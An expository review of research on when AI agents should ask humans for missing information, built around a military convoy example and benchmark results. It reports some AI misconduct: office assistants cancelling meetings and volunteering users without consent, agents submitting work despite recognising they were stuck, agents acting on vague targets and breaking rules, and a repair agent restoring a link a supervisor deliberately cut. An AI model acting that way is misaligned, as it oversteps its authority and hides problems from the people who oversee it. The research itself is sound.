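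*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gives the example of a robot that, after a failure such as dropping an object, can either carry out the repair that matches its own diagnosis or ask a person first. The person is right 80% of the time, gives no useful information 15% of the time and is wrong 5% of the time. If the penalty for asking is 1 unit, the robot should ask unless its diagnosis is at least 82% likely to be right. This threshold falls to 59% at a penalty of 3 and 24% at a penalty of 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask. Because the threshold applies to the robot's own accuracy, a robot that is poor at diagnosis should ask even about a failure that better software could diagnose easily.

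LookOut also limited how long it waited for a reply, waiting longer when it estimated that the user was more likely to want help. If the user ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared. It could safely stop waiting because the user could still open the calendar by hand, whereas a military agent that stops waiting for its commander usually has to make the decision itself.

### Handing over a decision and taking it back

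This went badly in 2000 for a group at the University of Southern California. Its Electric Elves system gave researchers software assistants, each called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found seminar speakers. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version failed.

That version learned from examples when to decide for its user and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely. Colleagues sat in meeting rooms while an assistant waited for its absent user to say whether he was coming. The researchers then had Friday decide for itself if the user had not replied within five minutes.

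This helped at first, but the time limit forced some assistants to make decisions they were not competent to make. One cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. Other failures had nothing to do with waiting for a reply. One assistant wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples, and another postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

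The five-minute limit did not depend on what would happen when it ran out. According to Scerri and colleagues, asking the user and then taking the decision back works well if the assistant decides about as well as the user, and badly if the user decides far better. A convoy agent told to wait ten minutes and then use its judgement would have the same weakness. If it chose the village road and the road was mined, the convoy would still enter the minefield after the wait.

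The researchers replaced the fixed rule with a plan for each situation. Under a plan, the agent could pass the decision to a person for a set time, take it back, pass it to someone else, or change the arrangements to allow more time. The researchers compared plans by estimating how good each person's decision would be, how soon that person was likely to reply, how fast the harm from waiting would grow, and how much disruption a postponement would cause. A user at a workstation replied in about five minutes on average, and one carrying a handheld device took about an hour.

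For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding at once scored 14.8 in the model, asking and later taking back control of the decision scored 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting where the user was only a passive participant and was away from the department, asking first scored 14.6, the same as deciding at once. The reply would probably have come too late to be useful.

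Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that after the change the assistants never repeated their worst mistakes, and that most of the remaining errors were like asking a few minutes too early. This is good evidence from daily use, although the group was studying its own assistants, and mishandling a meeting does much less harm than mishandling a convoy. Users could also forbid particular actions in particular circumstances, and the planning method guaranteed that the assistants would obey. Some users stopped their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime.

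Their theory agrees with the waiting rule on when to stop waiting. If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays the same, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should never take it back. It needs a reason to stop waiting, such as harm that grows at an increasing rate, a falling chance of a reply, or a cut-off. The convoy has such a reason at 04:40. The harm from keeping people waiting grew exponentially in the meeting model, which is why waiting without limit scored so badly there.

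Sometimes an agent can move the cut-off. Suppose the convoy agent can contact the receiving unit, and the orders allow that unit to accept delivery as late as 06:30. The convoy could then wait until 05:10. If the chance of an answer is 0.25 per period, the three extra periods add about 2.2 points. They add only 0.8 if the chance is 0.15, because the answer will probably not come. They add only 1.0 if the chance is 0.5, because the answer will probably have come already. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where moving the cut-off was most useful when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high.

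### Asking without stopping

So far the convoy has stood still while it waited, but an agent can often keep moving until it gets an answer. Suppose both routes begin with the same 20 minutes of road. The agent can send its question at 04:00 and start driving, which gives the commander two periods to reply before the trucks reach the fork. The convoy can then halt at the fork for up to 40 minutes and still take the village route and arrive by 06:00.

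With a 0.25 chance of an answer per period, and reception no worse on the move, the agent has a 44% chance of getting an answer before it has to halt. The whole plan is worth about 79.1 points, compared with 72.2 for halting at the start. Its gain over taking the detour without asking is now about 15 points, more than the 10 lost by transmitting. So the convoy should send the question if it can keep moving while it waits, but not if it has to stand still. If the starting point is being shelled, the convoy should leave at once, but it can still ask on the way.

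In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove a more general result about useful work and questions. In their model, an agent needs one missing piece of information to finish its task. In each period, it can search existing records for the information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question to a person, who has a fixed probability of being available in each period. The question stays open until the person answers or the agent finds the information and withdraws the question. Delay, searching, sending a question and answering one each carry a separate penalty.

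Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask early. The agent can work while it waits for the person, so asking may not delay anything, whereas searching for the answer takes up time it could have spent working. In their example, an agent is comparing suppliers for a manager who has not specified the longest acceptable delivery time. If it still has to calculate what each supplier would charge, it should ask straight away and do the calculations while it waits. If it has finished them, it should look for the answer in earlier orders before asking.

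In one worked case, a single unit of remaining work changed the best first move from searching to asking and raised the chance that the person would have to answer from 50% to 75%. The proof covers an agent that needs only one search to learn whether the records hold the information. In numerical tests where agents could search repeatedly, more work still led to more answers from the person in at least 88% of the settings.

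### Searching for the answer

The convoy agent may be able to find the commander's reason for the village rule on its own, perhaps in an earlier order, a minefield map or a report from another unit. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point the agent should stop looking.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with no other work needs two limits on failed searches, one for when to send its question and another for when to stop searching while the question is open. After it has asked, another search is worthwhile if

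*q* × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the search succeeds, *c* is the number of points lost by searching, and *η* is the number lost by taking up the person's time to answer. The expected harm from waiting for the person is *w*/*a*, which is 12 points for the convoy when *a* = 0.25. Ignoring the commander's time, a search that loses one point is therefore worth making if it has more than about an 8% chance of success. The 04:40 cut-off makes searching even more valuable, because an agent without an answer by then has to guess.

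The penalty for sending the question affects only how many searches should fail before the agent asks. Suppose the person is available half the time, the records have a 60% chance of holding the information, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 1 and each search a penalty of 0.1. If the penalty for sending the question is at most 1.5, the agent should ask at once. It should wait for one failed search if the penalty is 3, three if it is 8 and six if it is 60. In every case, once it has asked, it should keep searching until five searches have failed. A convoy near enemy direction finders risks being located when it transmits, so its agent should search its own files thoroughly before breaking radio silence.

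This model applies no penalty for withdrawing a question, and the option can lower the total penalty even though it leads the agent to ask more often. Over a military radio, withdrawing a question would require a second transmission, so an agent that finds the answer itself would often do better to stay silent and let the unneeded reply arrive. Wang and colleagues also assume that anything a search finds is correct. A convoy agent might find that the village was off limits last week because of a road repair, which engineers have since finished, and wrongly conclude that it no longer needs to ask.

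### Steps that suit either answer

The shared stretch of road is useful whichever requirement comes first. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that looks for steps like this. In one task, people used a joystick to guide a fork towards a piece of food while the robot tried to work out which piece they wanted.

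Many earlier systems helped only when they could predict the person's goal with confidence. In the feeding task, one such system took 29.4 seconds on average to reach that confidence and helped for only 31% of the time. The new method chose the movements expected to work best on average across all the possible goals. It turned the fork the right way and moved it closer to all the food before it was clear which piece the person wanted. People finished sooner and used the joystick less, and they preferred this method for feeding, though not for a simpler grasping task.

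Common steps aren't always available. When the robot's hand was directly between two objects, no movement brought it closer to both. Similarly, if the convoy's two routes leave in opposite directions, the agent can't make progress along both, but it can still check the loads or turn the trucks around so they are ready to leave.

### Acting first and accepting a correction

An agent can also choose a route now and change it if the commander objects. In the case where the routes share no road, the convoy could set off on the detour at 04:00. If the commander replies by 04:20 that the deadline comes first, the trucks can turn round, reach the village road by 04:40 and arrive at 06:00. The chance of a reply by 04:20 is 44%, so the plan is worth about 74.5 points, minus any loss from the drive back. That is slightly better than halting until 04:40, because the convoy doesn't stand exposed on the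 road. It also gets further along the detour if no answer comes.

The plan works because the convoy can undo the first 20 minutes of the detour but not driving over a mine. *AquaMend* (2026), a method for robots that may have acted on a false belief, compares the cost of checking the belief with the expected cost of repairing the damage later. The comparison excludes irreversible actions that the robot has already carried out, because no finite repair cost applies to them. If a correction would require undoing such an action, the robot has to hand the correction to someone else. Cancelling a planned step that the robot has not begun may cost nothing. By the same reasoning, the convoy agent can start down the detour provisionally, but it should treat entering the village as final.

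The commander can correct an assumption only by knowing that the agent made it. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) compared 18 language models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models more often left them unstated. If an agent takes the detour without mentioning the conflict in its orders, the commander may see trucks moving on a map and not know there was a choice to correct. The plan is workable if the agent reports which route the convoy has taken, why, and by what time it could still turn back.

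### Several agents and one commander

A commander may have questions waiting from several agents. Wang and colleagues show that no fixed ranking of individual questions always gives the best order, because the best order depends on what else is waiting. In their example, the agent on an urgent task could probably answer its own question from its records, while the agent on a less urgent task probably couldn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer the urgent task's question first. If there is also a third task, with a question that only the person can answer, the less urgent of the original two should go first, because the urgent task's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free sooner for the third.

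The method estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other by sharing the same person, then uses these estimates to decide which agents should ask, search or work. In tests on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible. It reduced cost by an average of 18% compared with always asking about the most important open task, and by 29% compared with searching once and then asking.

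Always asking was reasonable when the person was always available, performing 6% worse on average than the best possible policy. It performed 60% worse than the best possible when the person was available only a quarter of the time. With 48 tasks, the method did 12% better than letting each agent decide as if it had the person to itself. Agents deciding separately tended to ask too much and search too little because none of them accounted for the delay its question caused the others.

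Wang and colleagues then had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four. The agents made no errors, so the differences came from when they asked and searched. With the person available a quarter of the time and searches expensive, the method saved 11% on average compared with agents deciding separately. The saving varied widely across the ten groups, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, so its size is uncertain, although the average is close to the 9% the model predicted.

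The method needs an estimate of how often the person is available. When the researchers set it 0.2 too low, average costs were still within 1% of the best possible, but in the worst case they were 10% above. An estimate for a headquarters under attack could easily be off by more than 0.2.

The model leaves out the convoy's hardest choice, whether to act on a guess, because its agents keep searching or waiting until they have the information, however long that takes. The office assistants' plans are a better guide to what the convoy should do at 04:40. The model also treats the person's availability in each period as independent of the last, whereas a satellite link that has just opened is likely to stay open for some minutes. Wang and colleagues point out that when availability comes in sessions, agents should have their questions ready before a session starts. For the convoy, this means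 writing the message about the two routes while the link is down.

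## What tests show about when language-model agents ask

The waiting rule treats an answer as equally useful whenever it arrives before the cut-off. That suits a convoy halted at the roadside, but a late answer may be less useful to an agent that keeps working, because more of its work already depends on a guess. In May 2026, Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly answers become less useful. They and others have also measured how often language models ask, mostly on office and coding tasks where a simulated person replies at once.

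### How an answer loses value as work proceeds

Gulati and colleagues used 84 tasks that Pu and colleagues had made incomplete by removing information. The tasks came from three benchmarks, which are standard task sets for comparing models. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro tests the repair of real code. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted tasks from all three benchmarks, while DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas.

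The agents could not ask questions in this part of the study. The researchers first counted how many actions each model took with complete instructions. They then ran it with incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. The information came in a casual message from the user, such as one saying that the result should be in CSV format. For comparison, the agents also did each task with complete instructions, and again with the information missing throughout. Three attempts at each version made 6,048 runs. An agent that gets the information at 70% is much like one whose commander replies late, except that it does not know a reply is coming.

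Gulati and colleagues expected an answer to lose value as actions that depend on it pile up, and they put a bound on what remains:

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

*V*(0) is the answer's value at the start, and *V*(*t*) is its value at time *t*. *C*(*t*) is the agent's commitment, the fraction of its actions that depend on the missing information. If an answer is worth 24 points at the start and commitment has reached a quarter, the answer is worth at most 18. The reasoning is that the agent cannot undo that quarter of its actions, so the answer can improve only the rest. The answer may be worth even less if fitting the old work to the new information takes effort.

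The definition of commitment has a flaw. Gulati and colleagues measure it as a fraction of the actions taken so far, and they also argue that the goal shapes every later action. If both were right, an answer about the goal would be worthless after a single step, but their results show that it isn't. The bound makes more sense if commitment is a fraction of all the actions in the task, though it still treats every action as equally important.

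For example, suppose the convoy's two routes share no road and it sets off on the detour at 04:00. By 04:20 it has driven a twelfth of the way, so under the bound an answer could still be worth up to 22 of its original 24 points. A minute later the trucks can no longer get back to the village road by 04:40, and the answer is too late to use. The bound still holds, but anyone who took it as an estimate would badly overestimate how long the convoy could wait for an answer.

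The scores below are the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
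| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned its goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. At 70%, the information no longer helped. One task required data suitable for a spreadsheet, and without more detail the models chose the wrong file format. Models that learned the right format halfway through often had to discard three to five actions, and those told at 90% had already finished. Information about missing inputs became less useful more gradually, probably because an agent can find some of those inputs by looking around.

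In the coding tests on SWE-Bench Pro, information about goals, inputs and constraints still helped agents when it arrived 90% of the way through a task. This contradicts the study's abstract, which states that any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. The clearest case of harm came from supplying a missing input late on MCP-Atlas, where scores fell from 0.33 to 0.25, but that could be chance because the comparison covered only 28 pairs of model and task. If communications return late, a commander should usually still answer the agent's question.

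TheAgentCompany was too hard to show much about timing, since even agents with complete instructions succeeded in at most 29% of cases. Success rates correlated strongly across models, which Gulati and colleagues interpret as a sign that the effects of timing depend on the task, not the model. But the correlation would also be high if the same tasks were difficult for all the models.

The convoy is missing a constraint and some context, the two kinds of information for which the evidence is weakest. On MCP-Atlas, knowing the constraint from the start didn't help, so the results can't show how delay affects its value. There were too few context tasks to draw a conclusion. The coding results suggest that a constraint stays useful for a long time, but an agent can rewrite code that breaks a rule, while a convoy that learns about the mines after entering the village may be unable to correct its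 mistake.

### How often models ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on office tasks from TheAgentCompany in which the agents could ask at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal had lost most of its value by that point. The models had been told that information might be missing and that they should ask for it, so these rates may overstate how often they would ask unprompted.

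Pu and colleagues had measured the same three models in February 2026, and some of their rates are very different:

| Model | MCP-Atlas (Pu) | SWE-Bench Pro (Pu) | TheAgentCompany (Pu) | TheAgentCompany (Gulati) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 81% | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 79% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but Claude asked in 79% of runs in one study and 23% in the other, on tasks from the same benchmark. The two studies selected different tasks and used different prompts, so a commander shouldn't treat a published rate as a fixed property of a model.

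How often an agent asks also depends on its scaffolding, the software around the model. In July, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on computer maintenance tasks such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex scaffolding and 10.5% in OpenCode. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code and 38.3% in OpenCode. DeepSeek V4, tested only in OpenCode, asked in 1.7%.

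Ji and colleagues conclude that the tendency to ask comes mainly from the model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found more variation between scaffoldings than between models. Their October results cover GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, each in four scaffoldings. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw scaffolding and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. NullClaw accounts for most of the variation between scaffoldings, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. A unit would still need to test the exact combination of model and scaffolding it plans to use.

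Asking more often does not reliably produce better work. In the 300 sessions, GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its tasks and Claude, which never asked more than once, completed 11%. But in Pu and colleagues' coding tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91% when it could ask, while Claude rarely asked and stayed at 79%.

An agent may also be less likely to ask about a vague detail than a missing one. Pu and colleagues had a language model split each instruction into pieces and score how essential and how guessable each piece was. They then removed pieces that were essential and hard to guess. When they instead replaced a piece with vague words, agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas a complete omission was sometimes easier to notice. An order to "unload at the usual place" could therefore be more dangerous than one that doesn't mention unloading.

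### Missed questions and needless ones

The convoy's gap appears only after the trucks are on the road. In April 2026, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* tested whether agents notice gaps that emerge this way. Human experts planted three to five gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks. Some were missing values, others were ambiguous requests, and about a fifth were contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern California schools that named schools in the south.

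The agent could ask a simulated person questions. The person answered those about a gap deliberately left in the task and replied "irrelevant question" to any others. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking.

They scored the questions in two ways. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, so it falls when the agent misses a question it should have asked. Precision is the share of questions that addressed a gap, so it falls with needless questions. Ask-F1 combines the two:

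Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that sends 50 questions to cover four gaps out of five has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. These are the results on the database tasks, where a pass means at least one success in three attempts:

| Model | Passed with complete instructions | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
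|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

On the coding tasks, no model passed more than 9.4% when it had to ask, and none asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps. The pass rates are low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass, so finding three out of four counted as a failure.

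Claude's recall on the database tasks fell from 61% to 11% when it could read the instructions but not explore the database. Most gaps became visible only during the work. Contradictions could often be found beforehand, because the instructions contained both conflicting statements. The convoy's orders contain no contradiction until the road is blocked, so careful reading would not have helped.

Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which would rarely suit a commander. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about more gaps than GPT-5.4 (34.6% against 27.0%) but scored lower because only about a quarter of its questions addressed a real gap. Claude's approach would probably be better with a safe link, but GPT-5.4's could be better if every transmission might draw artillery fire.

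The score also gives no credit to an agent for reporting an assumption. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, distinguishes between agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and continue, and agents that show no sign of noticing a gap. This distinction would be useful in a military test because a commander can correct a stated assumption.

### Noticing a gap and acting on it

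An agent may detect that something is missing and still not ask. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify thousands of failures. In 45% of the cases the classifier labelled as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often acted confidently on wrong beliefs. Better detection of gaps would help an agent that acts on wrong beliefs, but not much if the agent has already recognised that it is stuck.

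*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, March 2026) tested a system in which one agent watches the record of the work for signs of missing information while another explores and edits the code. The two agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 69.40% of a set of incomplete coding tasks, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that did both jobs.

The abstract of the June revision of *Ask or Assume?* keeps the 69.40% figure and extends the result to open-weight models. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article, gives the revised figures in more detail. Claude solved 54.80% when it could not ask and 70.40% with complete instructions. A March summary of *Ask or Assume?* gave the second figure as 70.80%, a difference too small to affect the conclusion. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, also reached 69.40% with two agents, compared with 61.60% with one.

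According to the same article, the two-agent system with Claude asked on 68.8% of tasks, with about three questions each time. On the tasks where it did not ask, it succeeded about as often as an agent that had no way to ask, so it was mostly right not to ask. Kimi asked on 87% of tasks and averaged almost nine questions, more than three times as many overall, but got the same final score. On a coding task the extra questions take up the user's time, but a convoy that asked three times as many questions would give the enemy three times as many chances to locate it.

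Splitting the work between two agents also moved questions earlier. With Claude, the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the task, while the two-agent system asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages. If the timing results hold here, asking earlier could explain part of the improvement.

*CONTRA* (2026), however, reports that Edwards and Schuster's method often misses necessary questions. The tests, run in October, used agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an older GPT model. The paper's own method, which generates many possible questions and then filters them, had the best F1 score with all four models. Because this comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, an independent one would be more convincing.

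Training can also improve an agent's judgement. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open-weight model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each that did not, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. Precision, recall and the pass rate all rose on new tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests the model learned something general about when to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a similar reward for questions that reduce uncertainty.

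With those rewards, asking a question raises the agent's expected reward whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap, even before counting the final reward. That threshold is reasonable when a needless question only irritates someone. A developer training the convoy agent would have to raise the penalty, and would ideally vary it with the danger of transmitting so that the agent did not learn to ask equally readily in every situation.

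### Whether the stakes change the decision to ask

Pu and colleagues came closest to testing an agent that has a reason not to ask. They added a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and ran it 300 times with each version of the note. When the note described a supervisor sitting beside the agent and told it not to guess, Claude asked 266 questions. When the note described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. Being able to ask improved its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive.

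Claude seems to have been selective about which questions it dropped. It asked most when the missing information was essential and the supervisor was waiting, and least when it could work out the information and the executive was busy. But the notes described the user and also told Claude when to ask. The test shows that a model can follow a rule about interruptions, and a commander could write a similar rule about breaking radio silence. It doesn't show that a model would work out for itself how much danger justifies a question.

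Ji and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that agents will ask more often when a mistake could do more damage. They wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 kinds of maintenance task, varying how clearly each stated the action and identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was small and in 64.0% when the instruction pointed to a shared or live system. They asked more when the target was unclear. The researchers suggest that several possible targets give the agent an obvious question to ask, whereas danger alone doesn't point to any missing fact.

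When agents acted on the vaguest descriptions of the target, only 8.6% of their actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 67.9% when the target was clear. They usually picked a plausible object and went ahead. The convoy has two named routes, so its agent might well think to ask which one to take. Learning that one of the roads could be mined probably wouldn't make it any more likely to ask, although it should, according to the calculation in points. The people in the sledgehammer experiment barely reacted to higher stakes either, so a human driver might not do much better.

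Deployed agents also stop to request permission, which is different from asking for missing information. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its Claude Code agent approve 93% of these requests. Many of the requests may have deserved approval, but the company also saw signs of fatigue and introduced a mode with fewer interruptions. An agent should treat a commander's approval as weak evidence if the commander approves messages by habit, and in the convoy example an answer that was right only two times in three had no value.

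### Army staff exercises

Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 give some idea of what happens when military staff plan with a language model and something is missing. The participants used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network (Wilcox and Metcalf, *AI Command and Staff*, 2026).

In an exercise on 18 July, a team asked Donovan for a plan early in a war game set in the Pacific. The plan looked sound but did not allow for the resources available. The players discovered this thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the mistake nearly lost the team the game. They don't make clear whether the players had told Donovan about the limits, so it may have either ignored its instructions or filled a gap without asking.

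The other exercise, on 1 July, concerned a Chinese cyber attack. Taiwan was not mentioned in the scenario, the students' policy proposals or Donovan's output. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that such models cannot reason about anything outside their data. One omission is too little evidence for so broad a claim, particularly as the students also left Taiwan out.

Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. Donovan was advising people in a room, not carrying out a mission alone, and nobody counted the questions it asked. Much stronger models have also since replaced GPT-4o. The first exercise is still relevant to an agent in the field because it shows how a confident plan can discourage questions from the people best placed to notice what is missing. A commander who receives only the convoy's chosen route may be just as slow to ask what the agent assumed.

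### Questions that nobody answers

In most of these tests, the person always answers correctly and immediately, so the gains from asking are likely larger than an agent would get over a military link. Huang and colleagues removed the person, so their agents could ask but never got a reply. Each run lasted at most five minutes.

They adapted 48 computer tasks and made six incomplete versions of each. In three versions the goal, context or constraints were missing, and in the other three they were ambiguous. Across 20,160 runs, they recorded whether the agent finished the intended task and whether it kept to the rules in the complete instructions, including any they had removed:

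| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents with no clear goal rarely finished the task, in some cases because they had stopped to ask. Agents without clear constraints finished about as often as usual but broke the rules along the way. An agent can hardly be blamed for breaking a rule it never saw, so the runs with ambiguous constraints are a better comparison for the convoy, which knows the village rule but not how far it applies. In those runs, agents broke the rules more than half the time.

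Huang and colleagues also estimated how much replies would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked, they replaced the result with the average that the same model and scaffolding achieved with complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 33.7% to 36.8% when constraints were ambiguous, because the agents seldom asked about them. On these figures, a better radio would do little for the convoy unless its agent also asked about rules more often.

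The benchmark counts an agent that stops to wait for an answer as not having finished, even when waiting was right. The tasks also gave the agents no reason to expect silence and no estimate of when a reply might come. An agent on a jammed link would need both kinds of information to decide how long to wait.

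## What an agent can conclude from silence

If the convoy agent sends its question at 04:00 and has heard nothing by 04:10, it is in the same position as Huang and colleagues' agents. Whether it should wait, ask again or choose a road depends on why it has heard nothing.

### Why a commander may not reply

| What happened | What the commander knows | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The question never reached headquarters | Nothing about the blocked road | Sending the question again |
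| The answer never reached the convoy | Everything, and may believe the convoy has the answer | Asking headquarters to repeat it |
| The commander is busy or asleep | Nothing yet, although the message has arrived | Waiting, or asking for a deputy |
| The commander sees no need to answer | Everything | Going ahead as proposed, if both sides agreed beforehand that silence means approval |
| The enemy is blocking the link | At most that the link is down | Moving, changing frequency or acting without an answer |

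The headquarters radio can send an automatic receipt when a message arrives, before anyone reads it. An agent that gets a receipt knows that repeating the question is probably pointless. If no receipt comes, either the question or the receipt has gone missing. *Real-time Tracking in a Status Update System with an Imperfect Feedback Channel* (2024) derives the probability of each. If a question arrives with probability *s* and a receipt gets back with probability *r*, then

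P(question arrived | no receipt) = *s*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *s* × *r*)

Suppose the convoy transmits at low power, so its question reaches headquarters 60% of the time, while a receipt from the stronger headquarters transmitter gets back 90% of the time. If no receipt comes, there is only a 13% chance that headquarters has the question, so sending it again could help. If instead the question gets through 90% of the time and the receipt 60%, the chance is 78%, and repeating the question would probably waste a transmission.

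The agent's own side may also have cut the link on purpose. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) gives the example of a supervisor who disconnects a relay to stop some agents from sending dispatches. A repair agent sees only a broken link and sets up a replacement, which lets the forbidden dispatches resume. The convoy agent should check whether its orders could explain the silence before it looks for a way around a dead link.

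### How silence changes the decision to wait

Under the waiting rule, the convoy should wait another ten minutes only if the chance of an answer in that time is above 0.125. The earlier calculations kept that chance constant, but each ten minutes without an answer makes it more likely that the enemy is jamming the link, which lowers the chance of an answer in the next ten.

Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to a working link that delivers an answer in a quarter of periods, and 0.4 to a fully jammed one. The chance of an answer in the first period is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If none comes, the agent updates its belief using Bayes' rule:

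P(link works | one silent period) = (0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4) = 0.53

The chance of an answer in the second period is therefore 0.53 × 0.25, or about 0.132.

| Time | Probability that the link works | Chance of an answer in the next period | Expected gain from waiting one more period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.6 |
| 04:10 | 0.53 | 0.132 | 0.2 |
| 04:20 | 0.46 | 0.114 | −0.3 |
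| 04:30 | 0.39 | 0.097 | −0.7 |

The agent should wait two periods and then take the detour at 04:20. An agent that kept using 0.15 would wait until 04:40, expecting to gain 1.9 points but actually gaining about 0.1. Even the better plan gains less than one point, so the calculation is useful only to an agent that has already asked.

Silence is stronger evidence of jamming when the link is normally fast. If a working link delivered an answer in half of all periods, three silent periods would raise the probability of jamming from 0.40 to 0.84, compared with 0.61 on the slower link. The agent should still wait longer on the faster link, acting at 04:30 instead of 04:20, because the chance of an answer in the next period starts at 0.30 and takes longer to fall below 0.125.

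Silence is evidence of jamming only if the commander could already have answered. If the commander is in a briefing until 04:30, the agent learns nothing about the link from twenty minutes of silence before then, and an answer becomes more likely once the briefing ends. The agent can also check whether it still receives routine broadcasts from headquarters. If it does, the enemy is probably not jamming the agent's receiver, although the agent's question may not have reached headquarters.

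### Why more messages cannot bring certainty

Asking for confirmation over an unreliable link never removes all doubt. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. The earliest published version, from 1975, involved gangsters, and Jim Gray gave the problem its military name in 1978.

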